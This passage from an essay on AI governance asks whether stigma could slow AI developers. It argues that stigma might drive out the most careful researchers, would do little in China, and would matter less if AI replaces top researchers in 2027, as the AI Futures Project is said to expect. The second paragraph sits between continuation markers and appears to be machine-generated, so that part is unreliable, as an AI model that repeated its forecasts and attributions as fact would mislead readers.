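Stigma could also leave companies with less careful researchers. Those who worry most about harming others would probably leave first, and companies might replace them with people who worry less. Stigma would also have little effect in China if enthusiasm for AI there is as strong as the polls suggest.

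A shortage of researchers caused by stigma would hurt a developer only while it needs them, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace even the best ones in 2027. Stigma would then have to work mainly through investors, customers and suppliers. Developers would still need to buy chips and electricity, but a company with tens of billions in revenue could pay for much of this without new investors.
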